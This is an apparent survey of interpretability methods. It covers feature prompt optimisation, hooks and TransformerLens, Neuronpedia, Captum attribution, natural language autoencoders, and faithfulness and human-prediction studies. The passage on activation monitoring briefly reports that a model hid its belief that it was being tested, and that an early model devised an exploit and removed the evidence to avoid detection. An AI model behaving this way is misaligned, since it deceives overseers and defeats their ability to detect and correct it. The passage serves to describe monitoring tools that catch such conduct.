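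In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) got a much more favourable result with 205 sparse autoencoder features from two language models. EPO's prompts activated 95% of the features more strongly than the top examples from a text corpus. But the team accepted prompts with a cross-entropy of up to 9, and raising the limit from 6 to 9 allows tokens that are, on average, about 20 times less probable. The studies also used different models and targets, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

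They improved EPO by having a second model occasionally rewrite the prompts. In one version, the software keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a text diffusion model fills in the rest. This beat standard EPO on 60% of features. Rewriting several tokens at once helps because single replacements can get stuck. For example, if a word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone may make the prompt worse. In a related test on models with a secret password, EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered one of two or three tokens.

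ADAPT starts from better prompts to avoid getting stuck. It builds these from tokens with high probability under the model, keeps them in several separate groups, and then alternates between replacing tokens based on the gradient and replacing them based on the model's predictions. On 486 features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of features and a higher activation than EPO for 79%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO, which also optimises for fluency, while the scores measure only activation.

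More surprisingly, Cardoso and colleagues found that adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered activations without making the prompts easier for three raters to interpret. Prompts with higher activations got better ratings even when they were gibberish. However, the raters also saw a description of each feature and real text that activated it, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted a known pattern. Fluency might matter more to someone who has only the prompt.

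### Hooks in practice

Searching for a prompt requires reading one activation. Most other experiments on transformers also require saving activations or changing them, and hooks can do all three. In outline:

```
saved = {}

function save(layer, input, output):
    saved["layer 12"] = copy(output)

function change(layer, input, output):
    output[last token] += 4 * direction
    return output

hook = model.layers[12].attach(save)
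model.run("The capital of France is")
hook.remove()

hook = model.layers[12].attach(change)
model.run("The capital of France is")
hook.remove()
```

The model calls the attached function each time it runs layer 12. `save` returns nothing, so the run continues as usual. `change` returns a new output, which every later layer works from instead. In PyTorch, `register_forward_hook` attaches such a function. If the hook for `change` isn't removed, it will alter every later run without warning.

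Small variations on this code cover most common experiments. Setting an activation to zero tests whether the model's output depends on it. Adding a direction, as above, is called steering. Copying an activation from one run into another is called patching. For example, a user could save layer 12's output at the last token of "The capital of Italy is" and insert it while the model processes the sentence about France. If the answer changed from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation must have carried information about the country or its capital.

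An ordinary hook captures only a module's inputs and outputs. A transformer's attention weights, which set how much each position takes from every other, exist only inside the attention module, and some fast implementations never store them. Layer names also differ between models, so code written for one may not run on another. Specialised packages exist largely to solve these two problems.

### TransformerLens and related packages

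TransformerLens gives corresponding parts of different language models the same names and adds hooks at points inside the models. Its `run_with_cache` method runs a prompt and returns the logits and the saved activations.

Until version 3, TransformerLens rebuilt every model inside its own transformer code. Each new architecture needed a fresh implementation, and any difference from the original could cause bugs, according to the package's migration guide. Version 3 introduced TransformerBridge, which wraps the original model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and translates its layer names. This increased the number of supported models from about 200 in version 2, according to the maintainer's progress note on the funding site Manifund, to more than 9,000 in over 50 families, according to the current README.

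The older class, HookedTransformer, still works in version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. Moving code to the new class, TransformerBridge, can also change the activations it produces. By default, TransformerBridge keeps the original weights, so its activations match those from Hugging Face. HookedTransformer by default folded some normalisation constants into neighbouring weights, which leaves the model's predictions the same but alters its intermediate activations. A sparse autoencoder trained on one class's activations may therefore give wrong feature values on the other's.

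NNsight works with PyTorch models in general, not only transformers. Users write changes to a model's activations as ordinary Python inside a block that surrounds the model's run, instead of attaching separate functions. They can send the experiment to a remote server if the model is too large for a local machine. NNsight keeps each model's own layer names, so code is harder to reuse across models than with TransformerLens.

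SAELens trains sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models and loads published autoencoders. It mostly complements the other packages, because the user still needs a way to collect activations and put edited ones back into the model.

Prisma brings the TransformerLens approach to vision transformers, for images and video, and includes trained sparse autoencoders. It is probably the most convenient of the four for studying a model such as CLIP, because it can save an activation for every image patch without custom hooks. It does not replace Horama, which is for generating images.

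### Feature pages on Neuronpedia

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands or millions of unnamed features. Neuronpedia is a website that gives each feature its own page, so people can examine it without running any code.

The most important part of the page is a list of text passages that activate the feature strongly, with the active tokens highlighted. These are maximally activating examples, now with an activation for every token. A histogram of how often and how strongly the feature is active helps distinguish a feature for one rare word from one for, say, any French text, which can stay active for a whole paragraph.

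The page also gives a short label, usually written by a language model that has read some of the passages, because people could not label millions of features by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline that uses language models to generate such labels and score their quality.

A feature's label can be wrong in ways that its top passages do not reveal. Graham and colleagues found a feature that responded mostly to the number "1" but had a misleading label. They gave GPT-4o the label and the top passages and asked for a prompt that would activate the feature, but the label misled it. EPO used neither and found prompts that worked. In another case, the passages suggested a feature for recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past. Across all the features they tested, GPT-4o's prompts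 beat the best passage only 17% of the time. This does not mean that 83% of the labels are wrong, because the best passage comes from a very large corpus and is hard to beat.

The steering test on Neuronpedia lets a user strengthen a feature while the model writes. It changes the residual stream **h** to

**h** + *c* **d**

where **d** is the feature's direction in the autoencoder's decoder and *c* is a strength that the user chooses. If a feature labelled "dogs" makes the model bring up dogs, the label gains some support.

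The list of passages shows what activates a feature, while steering shows how the feature affects the model's output, so the two can suggest different labels that are both right. For example, a feature might be active on opening quotation marks and make a closing one more likely later. The passages would suggest the label "opening quotation marks", but steering would produce closing ones. A small steering strength *c* may have no visible effect, and a very large one can make the model repeat itself whatever the direction represents.

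### Attributing an answer to parts of a prompt

A feature page describes a feature across many texts. Captum's prompt attribution concerns one prompt and one answer, and scores how much each part of the prompt contributed. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, demonstrate it with a template:

```
{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include
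```

The five blanks contain "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His". The answer to explain is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking."

As with images, the method needs a baseline. Text has no equivalent of a black image, and deleting a word often leaves a sentence that nobody would write, so the user supplies a realistic replacement for each blank, here "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". The method scores whole phrases such as "Palm Coast", because replacing their tokens separately would test the model on cities that do not exist.

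Captum then runs the model with different combinations of original and replacement values and measures the log probability of the answer. The table gives each blank's Shapley value, which is its average effect over many orders of replacement. For these scores, the researchers drew replacement names at random from common first names instead of always using "Sarah".

| Part of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
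|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | +1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| His | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

A positive score means the original value made the word more likely than the replacement value did. The scores must be changes in log probability, which is Captum's default for a chosen answer. The paper describes them as effects on probability, but a probability cannot change by 1.08. A score of +1.08 means "Palm Coast" multiplied the probability of golf by e^1.08, or about 3. The five scores for golf add up to 3.13, so together the five values multiplied its probability by about 23.

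Miglani and colleagues point out a possible gender bias, since "Dave" and "His" raise the probability of golf and lower that of cooking. Added together, their scores amount to roughly doubling the first probability and halving the second. But a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, so the last column applies to "cooking" only when it follows "playing golf, hiking, and". The scores might be quite different if cooking came first.

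The replacements can also produce mismatches when two blanks depend on each other. Changing the city but not the state produces "Seattle, FL", and changing the name but not the pronoun pairs "Sarah" with "His". With one replacement per blank, as above, 24 of the 32 possible combinations contain at least one such mismatch. Captum lets users group blanks so that they always change together. Grouping city with state and name with pronoun leaves eight combinations, all coherent, but the words in each group then share one score.

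Captum can also use gradients, which are faster but give less control. Because a token has no gradient of its own, Captum scores every number in the token's embedding and adds these up to get one score per token. The paper's template code imports `TextTemplateFeature`, but the release notes on Ecosyste.ms call the same class `TextTemplateInput`, so anyone copying the code should switch to the second name.

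### Translating activations into words

A person has to interpret attribution scores and feature pages. Several newer methods train a language model to do this instead. *LatentQA* introduced a decoder model that is trained on activations paired with questions and answers, and then answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar tool, the Activation Oracle, as a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. The user inserts activations into the copy's prompt and asks, for example, what the original model was about to say.

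Question-and-answer training needs examples with known answers, and nobody knows the right answer for most of what happens inside a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by testing whether a description contains enough information to recover the activation. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation **h** into a short text *z*, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces

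‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. It is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English in place of the list of features.

The discreteness of text is a problem here too, because gradients cannot pass back through a choice of words. The researchers therefore train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to better reconstructions.

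This objective does not require the text to describe the model's thinking accurately. A verbaliser could simply repeat the prompt that produced the activation. The reconstructor began as a copy of the same model, so it could in principle process that prompt and get nearly the same activation, but a person reading the text would learn nothing new. In practice, the descriptions contain more than the prompt. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an NLA indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although its output had not mentioned this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods.

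Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much the descriptions add. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text, probably because the activations contain information that it does not use when asked directly. But the verbaliser is also a language model, so it may have made some of the inferences itself.

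According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), NLA descriptions also contain verifiably false claims about the input text, at a rate that does not fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem by adding a second language model that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. They did this only for the last 50 training steps, because longer use made the descriptions vague. The second model can check only claims about the text, such as whether it mentions a dog, so a description could pass and still be wrong about the internal state of the model it describes.

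More training does not always make the descriptions more useful. Results on all the tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer. This is good evidence that accurate reconstruction and useful explanation are different goals.

Another limit is the computation required, since each description covers one activation and a long conversation has many thousands. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of several neighbouring activations. Averaging over 16 positions preserves a signal present at all of them but shrinks a signal present at only one to a sixteenth of its strength. Accordingly, averaging made it harder to recover a secret word that appeared mainly at the start of a reply. It made it easier to notice that a model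 was inventing information, until the averaging window became longer than the invented passage.

The Jacobian lens needs much less compute and produces a list of words instead of a paragraph. It uses gradients to build one fixed matrix for each layer, which converts an activation into the tokens it points towards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report as an early result that an improved version, the J++ lens, more reliably reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The J++ lens groups similar activations, discards the groups with poor results, and uses layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration, as well as an interactive version of NLAs.

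These tools have become more important as laboratories have changed their aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss what led to an action.

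Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. According to Bazzani and Mossing, auditors already commonly use NLAs before a model's release. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had devised an exploit and then removed the evidence, which the NLAs described as an attempt to avoid detection. Because NLA descriptions often contain false claims, a sensible use for now is to flag conversations for closer investigation with other methods.

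## Whether the outputs describe how the model works on ordinary inputs

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, plausible if it looks right to a person, and useful if it helps someone do a task, such as finding a fault. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if a classifier recognises horses by the grass around them, a heatmap that highlights the horse is plausible but not faithful.

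Researchers often measure plausibility because it is easier. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared heatmaps from five attribution methods with outlines of the relevant regions. One task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The best classifiers ranked a diseased image above a healthy one 87% of the time, yet only about 1% to 3% of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the outlines. Chance would give a similar figure, because the outlines covered 1.4% of the image on average. A comparison with outlines cannot show whether the classifiers relied on something elsewhere in the X-ray or the heatmaps were wrong.

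The two standards can also favour different methods. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.711 for agreement with object outlines on a vision transformer, against 0.644 for the best existing method. But when the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the output fell, a version of LRP designed for transformers did better, at 6.43 against 7.48 (lower is better).

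### Comparing visualisations with photographs, layer by layer

A generated image can activate its target strongly even if the network processes it differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They used GoogLeNet's output units because each responds to a known class, whereas nobody knows for certain what a hidden unit should respond to. A good visualisation for "cat" should contain features such as paws, so it should activate many of the same hidden units as photographs of cats.

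For each layer, they listed the activations produced by two images and computed Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images put the neurons in the same order of activation and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then placed the result on a scale:

score = (*r*ᵥ − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Here *r*ᵥ compares a visualisation with photographs of its class, *r*₁ compares photographs of the same class with each other, and *r*₀ compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the "cat" visualisation resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, while a score of 0 means it resembles a cat photograph no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

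The test covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten Lucent visualisations of each. A full comparison across the 138 layers and sub-layers counted in GoogLeNet would have taken about 1,800 years by the paper's estimate, so the test used a sample of the image pairs.

The score was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but they expected more similarity in the layers that respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

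One possible explanation is that the generated images are unfamiliar to the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recalculating *r*₁ and *r*₀ with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and with NINCO, a set of photographs of objects from outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, so unfamiliar objects alone do not explain the result. But they allow that generated images may be much further from the training data than NINCO photographs are.

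The test is also an imperfect measure of the path through the network because it compares all the neurons in a layer, including those with no effect on the class logit. A photograph of a cat on a sofa activates neurons that respond to the sofa, and a visualisation without a sofa does not, even if the network processes the cat in the same way. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the logit, much as *VITAL* does for hidden units, would measure the path more accurately.

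Layout also affects the result, because the comparison treats each position separately. A visualisation that repeats a cat's face across the frame will differ from a photograph with one face in the corner. Averaging each channel over all positions first would show how much of the difference comes from layout. Without that check, the result is good evidence that visualisations put the network in an unusual state, but weaker evidence that the network recognises the cat in a different way.

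*VITAL* includes a related comparison for five breeds of dog, using activations from the layer before the output. In a two-dimensional plot, the photographs formed five clusters, while images made with the Fourier method all fell on a single point outside them. Such plots distort distances, so this is only rough evidence. VITAL's own images fell in the middle of the correct clusters, as expected, since the method copies the activations of photographs.

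Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

### What the strongest input can guarantee

Their theorem applies to networks that nobody has tampered with. It assumes that feature visualisation works perfectly, giving the user the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible activations, along with the values of those activations. The user can then apply any rule to predict the unit's activation for other inputs. The theorem concerns how accurate such a rule is guaranteed to be.

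An image with two pixels is enough to show the difficulty. Let each pixel range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and take two units:

*u* = 0.9*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1
*v* = 0.1*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂ + 0.9

Units *u* and *v* both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. Their visualisations are identical because they show the sign of each weight but not its size. But if both pixels are white, *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.1, so any prediction based on the visualisation will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

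Without looking at the pictures, a user could always guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and would never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no rule is guaranteed to do better. Whatever the unit and the rule, some unit with exactly the same visualisation has an activation that the rule misses by at least half the range. More knowledge about the unit helps surprisingly little:

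| What the user knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation to any chosen accuracy? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a trained neural network | No | No |
| Brighter pixels only ever raise it, or only ever lower it | No | No |
| It is a convex function of the input | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
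| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |

So the user can have a guarantee only if they already know almost everything about the unit's form. The same problem arises with photographs as with generated images, because two units can share their ten most activating photographs and behave differently on the rest.

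The theorem assumes that the user sees only the extremes, and a visualisation made with a penalty can reveal more. Simonyan and colleagues maximised a score minus λ‖*I*‖². If the score is a weighted sum with weights **w**, and pixel values have no limits, the best image is

*I* = **w** / 2λ

This image is a scaled copy of the weights, so it would distinguish *u* from *v*. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could help in this way for weighted sums. But units deep inside a network are not weighted sums of pixels, so such an image shows much less about them.

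The theorem also describes the worst case, so it does not show how often training produces units that differ greatly but have the same visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues leave that frequency as an open problem, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could plausibly learn. The theorem covers errors on any possible input, including noise, whereas most users care about photographs. Visualisations could still be right about most units in practice, although the theorem rules out a guarantee.

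### Replies to the objection

Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualisation useful and recommend it, alongside real images, for exploring what a unit might do, but not for confirming a description of it. This advice is sensible, but it assumes their objection is correct and does not resolve it.

Visualisations are supposed to differ from photographs because optimisation is meant to separate what causes a unit to respond from what only correlates with the cause, as *Feature Visualization* argues. If a unit responds to horses' heads, its visualisation should leave out the grass that often appears with horses in photographs.

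*Probing the Probes* (2025) used generated images to show that some concept directions include background features. It compared directions learned by an ordinary classifier with directions learned with the help of object outlines. The images for the classifier's directions showed boats with more water, cars with more road, and horses with more grass or hay. Real images that matched the directions showed the same pattern, which supports the finding but also means that the generated images added little to it.

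This reply answers part of the objection. Leaving out the background lowers the similarity score, which should not count against a visualisation. But if the image isolates the cause, it should still activate the units that respond to paws or wings, so the low scores in the middle layers need another explanation. A useful control would be to cut objects out of photographs, place them on plain backgrounds and run the same test. If the cut-outs also scored close to 0, the test would mainly be measuring the background. If they scored close to 1, the objection would still hold.

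Making visualisations more like photographs only partly solves the problem, because it can bring the correlations back. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass their test and still mislead the user.

Another reply is to build networks whose units are simple enough for the theorem's exceptions to apply. This would address the theorem directly, but it wouldn't help with existing networks. The evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret is also limited. Geirhos and colleagues started from real images that strongly activated 84 GoogLeNet units, and measured how sharply the gradient turned as they optimised each image. Units whose optimisation paths started out straighter tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and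 the interpretability score). How far the whole path strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with interpretability (0.02).

### Randomisation tests for attribution

Attribution explains a real input, so the similarity test for generated images does not apply to it. However, a heatmap may show the structure of the photograph instead of what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

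The first test replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down to the first layer, and compares the heatmap with the original at each stage. The second test trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, with more than 95% accuracy on the training data. That copy has learned nothing general about the classes, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network if the method reflects what a network has learned.

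Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, because their heatmaps changed when the network's weights were randomised. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by Grad-CAM's, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data. Captum still offers guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

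The result for integrated gradients depended on the sign of the scores. With signs kept, the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With signs removed, it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages. Multiplying gradients by the input has the same effect, and a small example shows why. Take three pixels with values of 0, 0.1 and 0.9:

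| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gradients from one random network | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gradients from another random network | −1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.2 | −1.35 |

The signs change from one network to the other, but the sizes of the scores still follow those of the pixel values, so a heatmap of absolute values tends to resemble the photograph whatever the weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT responded to random weights when the researchers left out the multiplication by the input.

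### Disputes over the test

Later work accepted that an explanation should depend on the model but questioned what passing or failing the test shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. If a photograph contains one prominent object, the heatmaps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The researchers instead made images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. The paper concluded that the test gave no reason to prefer one method over the other.

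Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise does very well in the test. A common measure of similarity between two heatmaps, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, heatmaps with a covariance of 0.5 score about 0.50, and unrelated noise scores about 0.005. A low score counts as a pass, so a method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would pass easily. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may account for some of their success.

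They also argued that a faithful heatmap should sometimes change little when layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever the weights in the upper layers. The patch's score should therefore be close to zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In a ResNet, a signal can also bypass a randomised layer. When they randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the old ones, so similar explanations were appropriate.

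Tests that hide parts of the image produced a different ranking. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were better than plain or integrated gradients at identifying regions whose removal changed the prediction. Binder and colleagues therefore advise against using randomisation alone to rank methods. Their argument about intact lower layers is most relevant when only the upper layers are random. It is a weaker explanation for a heatmap that changes little when all layers are random, although even a random convolutional network may respond more to edges than to blank areas.

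### Randomisation results from 2026

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, tested a classifier on 40 photographs of apple leaves. The table gives the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomisation. A lower correlation means the heatmaps changed more.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
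| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The researchers conclude that image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, independently of what the classifier learned. This is a fair conclusion about the final layers, but the correlation falls to 0.26 when the whole network is randomised, so the map also depends on the earlier layers. The map may show which parts of a leaf the network responds to, but it is weak evidence about why the network chose one disease over another.

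*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a more extreme case. When the researchers randomised the last three layers of the classifier VGG16, the rank correlation for the SplitLRP method stayed at about 1.00. Those layers turn the network's image features into class scores, so a map that does not depend on them cannot explain the choice between classes. SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56 in the same test, so someone who used only that measure might have concluded that the map had changed substantially.

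The opposite mistake is to conclude that a heatmap has failed the randomisation test when its ranking of patches has changed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) studies a vision transformer that produces its own heatmap. After full randomisation, the most important tenth of the patches overlapped with the original by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, yet the cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.963. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, (5, 6) and (6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 although their order is reversed. Reporting the overlap of the top patches as well as a correlation would avoid both mistakes.

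*Playing the Network Backward* distinguishes the heatmap from the calculation behind it. The paper describes attribution as a distribution over paths from the output back to the input, and measures how much this distribution changed as the weights were randomised. The distribution changed sharply from the first randomised layer. Yet after full randomisation, the maps from one version of LRP had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals on a vision transformer, the highest of any method tested. The calculation depends on the learned weights, but adding up the paths to each pixel hides much of that dependence. The researchers accept that the randomisation test is still failed by the maps, which are normally all a user sees.

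### Tests beyond randomisation

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative. A more direct test is to change the input and check whether the output responds as the scores predict. The insertion test starts from a baseline, such as a blurred image, and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. The deletion test removes those pixels first. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion.

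These tests have the same problem with baselines as attribution itself. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of baseline strongly affects which methods rank highest. Replacing a black cat's fur with black pixels barely changes the image, so a heatmap that correctly highlights the fur will look unfaithful. With grey pixels, the same heatmap may do well. It is therefore better to run the test with several baselines than to trust the ranking from one.

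For hidden features, researchers can compare attribution scores with the effect of steering. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 sparse autoencoder features, steering at the last token. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had weak but statistically significant correlations (0.26 to 0.28) with the size of the effect. They did not significantly predict whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower the output. On this evidence, the scores are a rough guide to which features to test first.

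Randomising a model's weights is also a useful check on the features themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. An automatic label can therefore accurately describe what activates a feature even when the model has learned nothing.

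The same caution applies to edits. A successful edit shows that changing a direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder learned a feature the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions kept close to random values could work as well for edits as fully trained ones.

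## Whether the outputs help people predict a model or find its faults

Researchers have mostly tested whether explanations are useful by asking people to use them either to predict how a unit will respond to a new image or to find what makes a network give wrong answers. Most of the prediction studies below concern feature visualisation, and several compare generated images with a simpler alternative, the photographs that activate a unit most.

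### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that later studies adapted. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a channel in GoogLeNet and nine that activate it least. They then pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, activates the channel more. In one condition the 18 examples are generated with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and in another they are photographs from ImageNet.

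In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with generated images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no examples. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with generated images. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more.

A rough way to interpret these figures is to assume that a participant either knows the answer or guesses. If *k* is the share of trials in which they know it, their accuracy is

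*k* + (1 − *k*)/2

If participants either know the answer or guess between two equally likely options, an accuracy of 82% means that they know the answer in 64% of trials, and 92% means 84%. Real participants also act on hunches, but the calculation shows how much of a score can come from luck.

Further comparisons, some in a second experiment with 23 people, ruled out several explanations for the gap. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels chosen for their clear visualisations than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. When participants saw just one strongly activating example, they were still more accurate with photographs (73%) than with visualisations (about 65%).

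The photographs have an advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but it means the task doesn't measure whether a generated image reveals something missing from the photographs.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 study of vision models, raises the separate problem that participants may solve the task without understanding the unit. In one example, the least activating images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. A participant can reject the test photograph that resembles those images without knowing what the unit does detect. The paper proposes a control that replaces the strongly activating examples with images that carry almost no information about the unit. If the task measures only understanding, accuracy should then fall to 50%.

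This shortcut may have raised both scores in the original experiment, where three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions. But it cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs, because the comparison with one example did not include the least activating images.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A second version of the task removes this shortcut because both test images come from the same photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the channel's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

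This directly tests the main argument for generated images, that they isolate the cause of an activation. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, a generated image should help people predict the effect of covering the eyes.

The study involved 323 people recruited online, with 50 in each of five conditions:

| Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated images | About 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66% to 67% |
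| None | 60% |

Examples of any kind helped a little, but generated images had no significant advantage over the others. Showing generated images and photographs side by side, as *Feature Visualization* does, was no better in this task than showing only one of them.

Simple rules that ignore the network came close to these scores. Always choosing the copy in which the square covered less of the main object gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy in which the square covered the plainer area. Inattention probably does not explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the whole test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

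The size of the square may hide some of the benefit of generated images. A square that covers a dog's eyes may also cover its snout, in which case knowing that only the eyes matter doesn't help. Accuracy was close to chance for most channels and high for a few, and it tended to be higher when the two copies produced very different activations.

Participants often disagreed. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa between participants never exceeded about 0.40, and people who saw generated images were relatively inconsistent. One person's reading of a visualisation is therefore weak evidence of what another person would learn from it.

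### Larger models and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet was already old when these studies took place. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused the task with two different photographs to test whether newer networks are easier to understand. They collected answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine models, the largest of which had 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet.

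With photographs as examples, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Units were no easier to predict in larger models or in models trained on more data, and those in two of the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder to predict than those in GoogLeNet.

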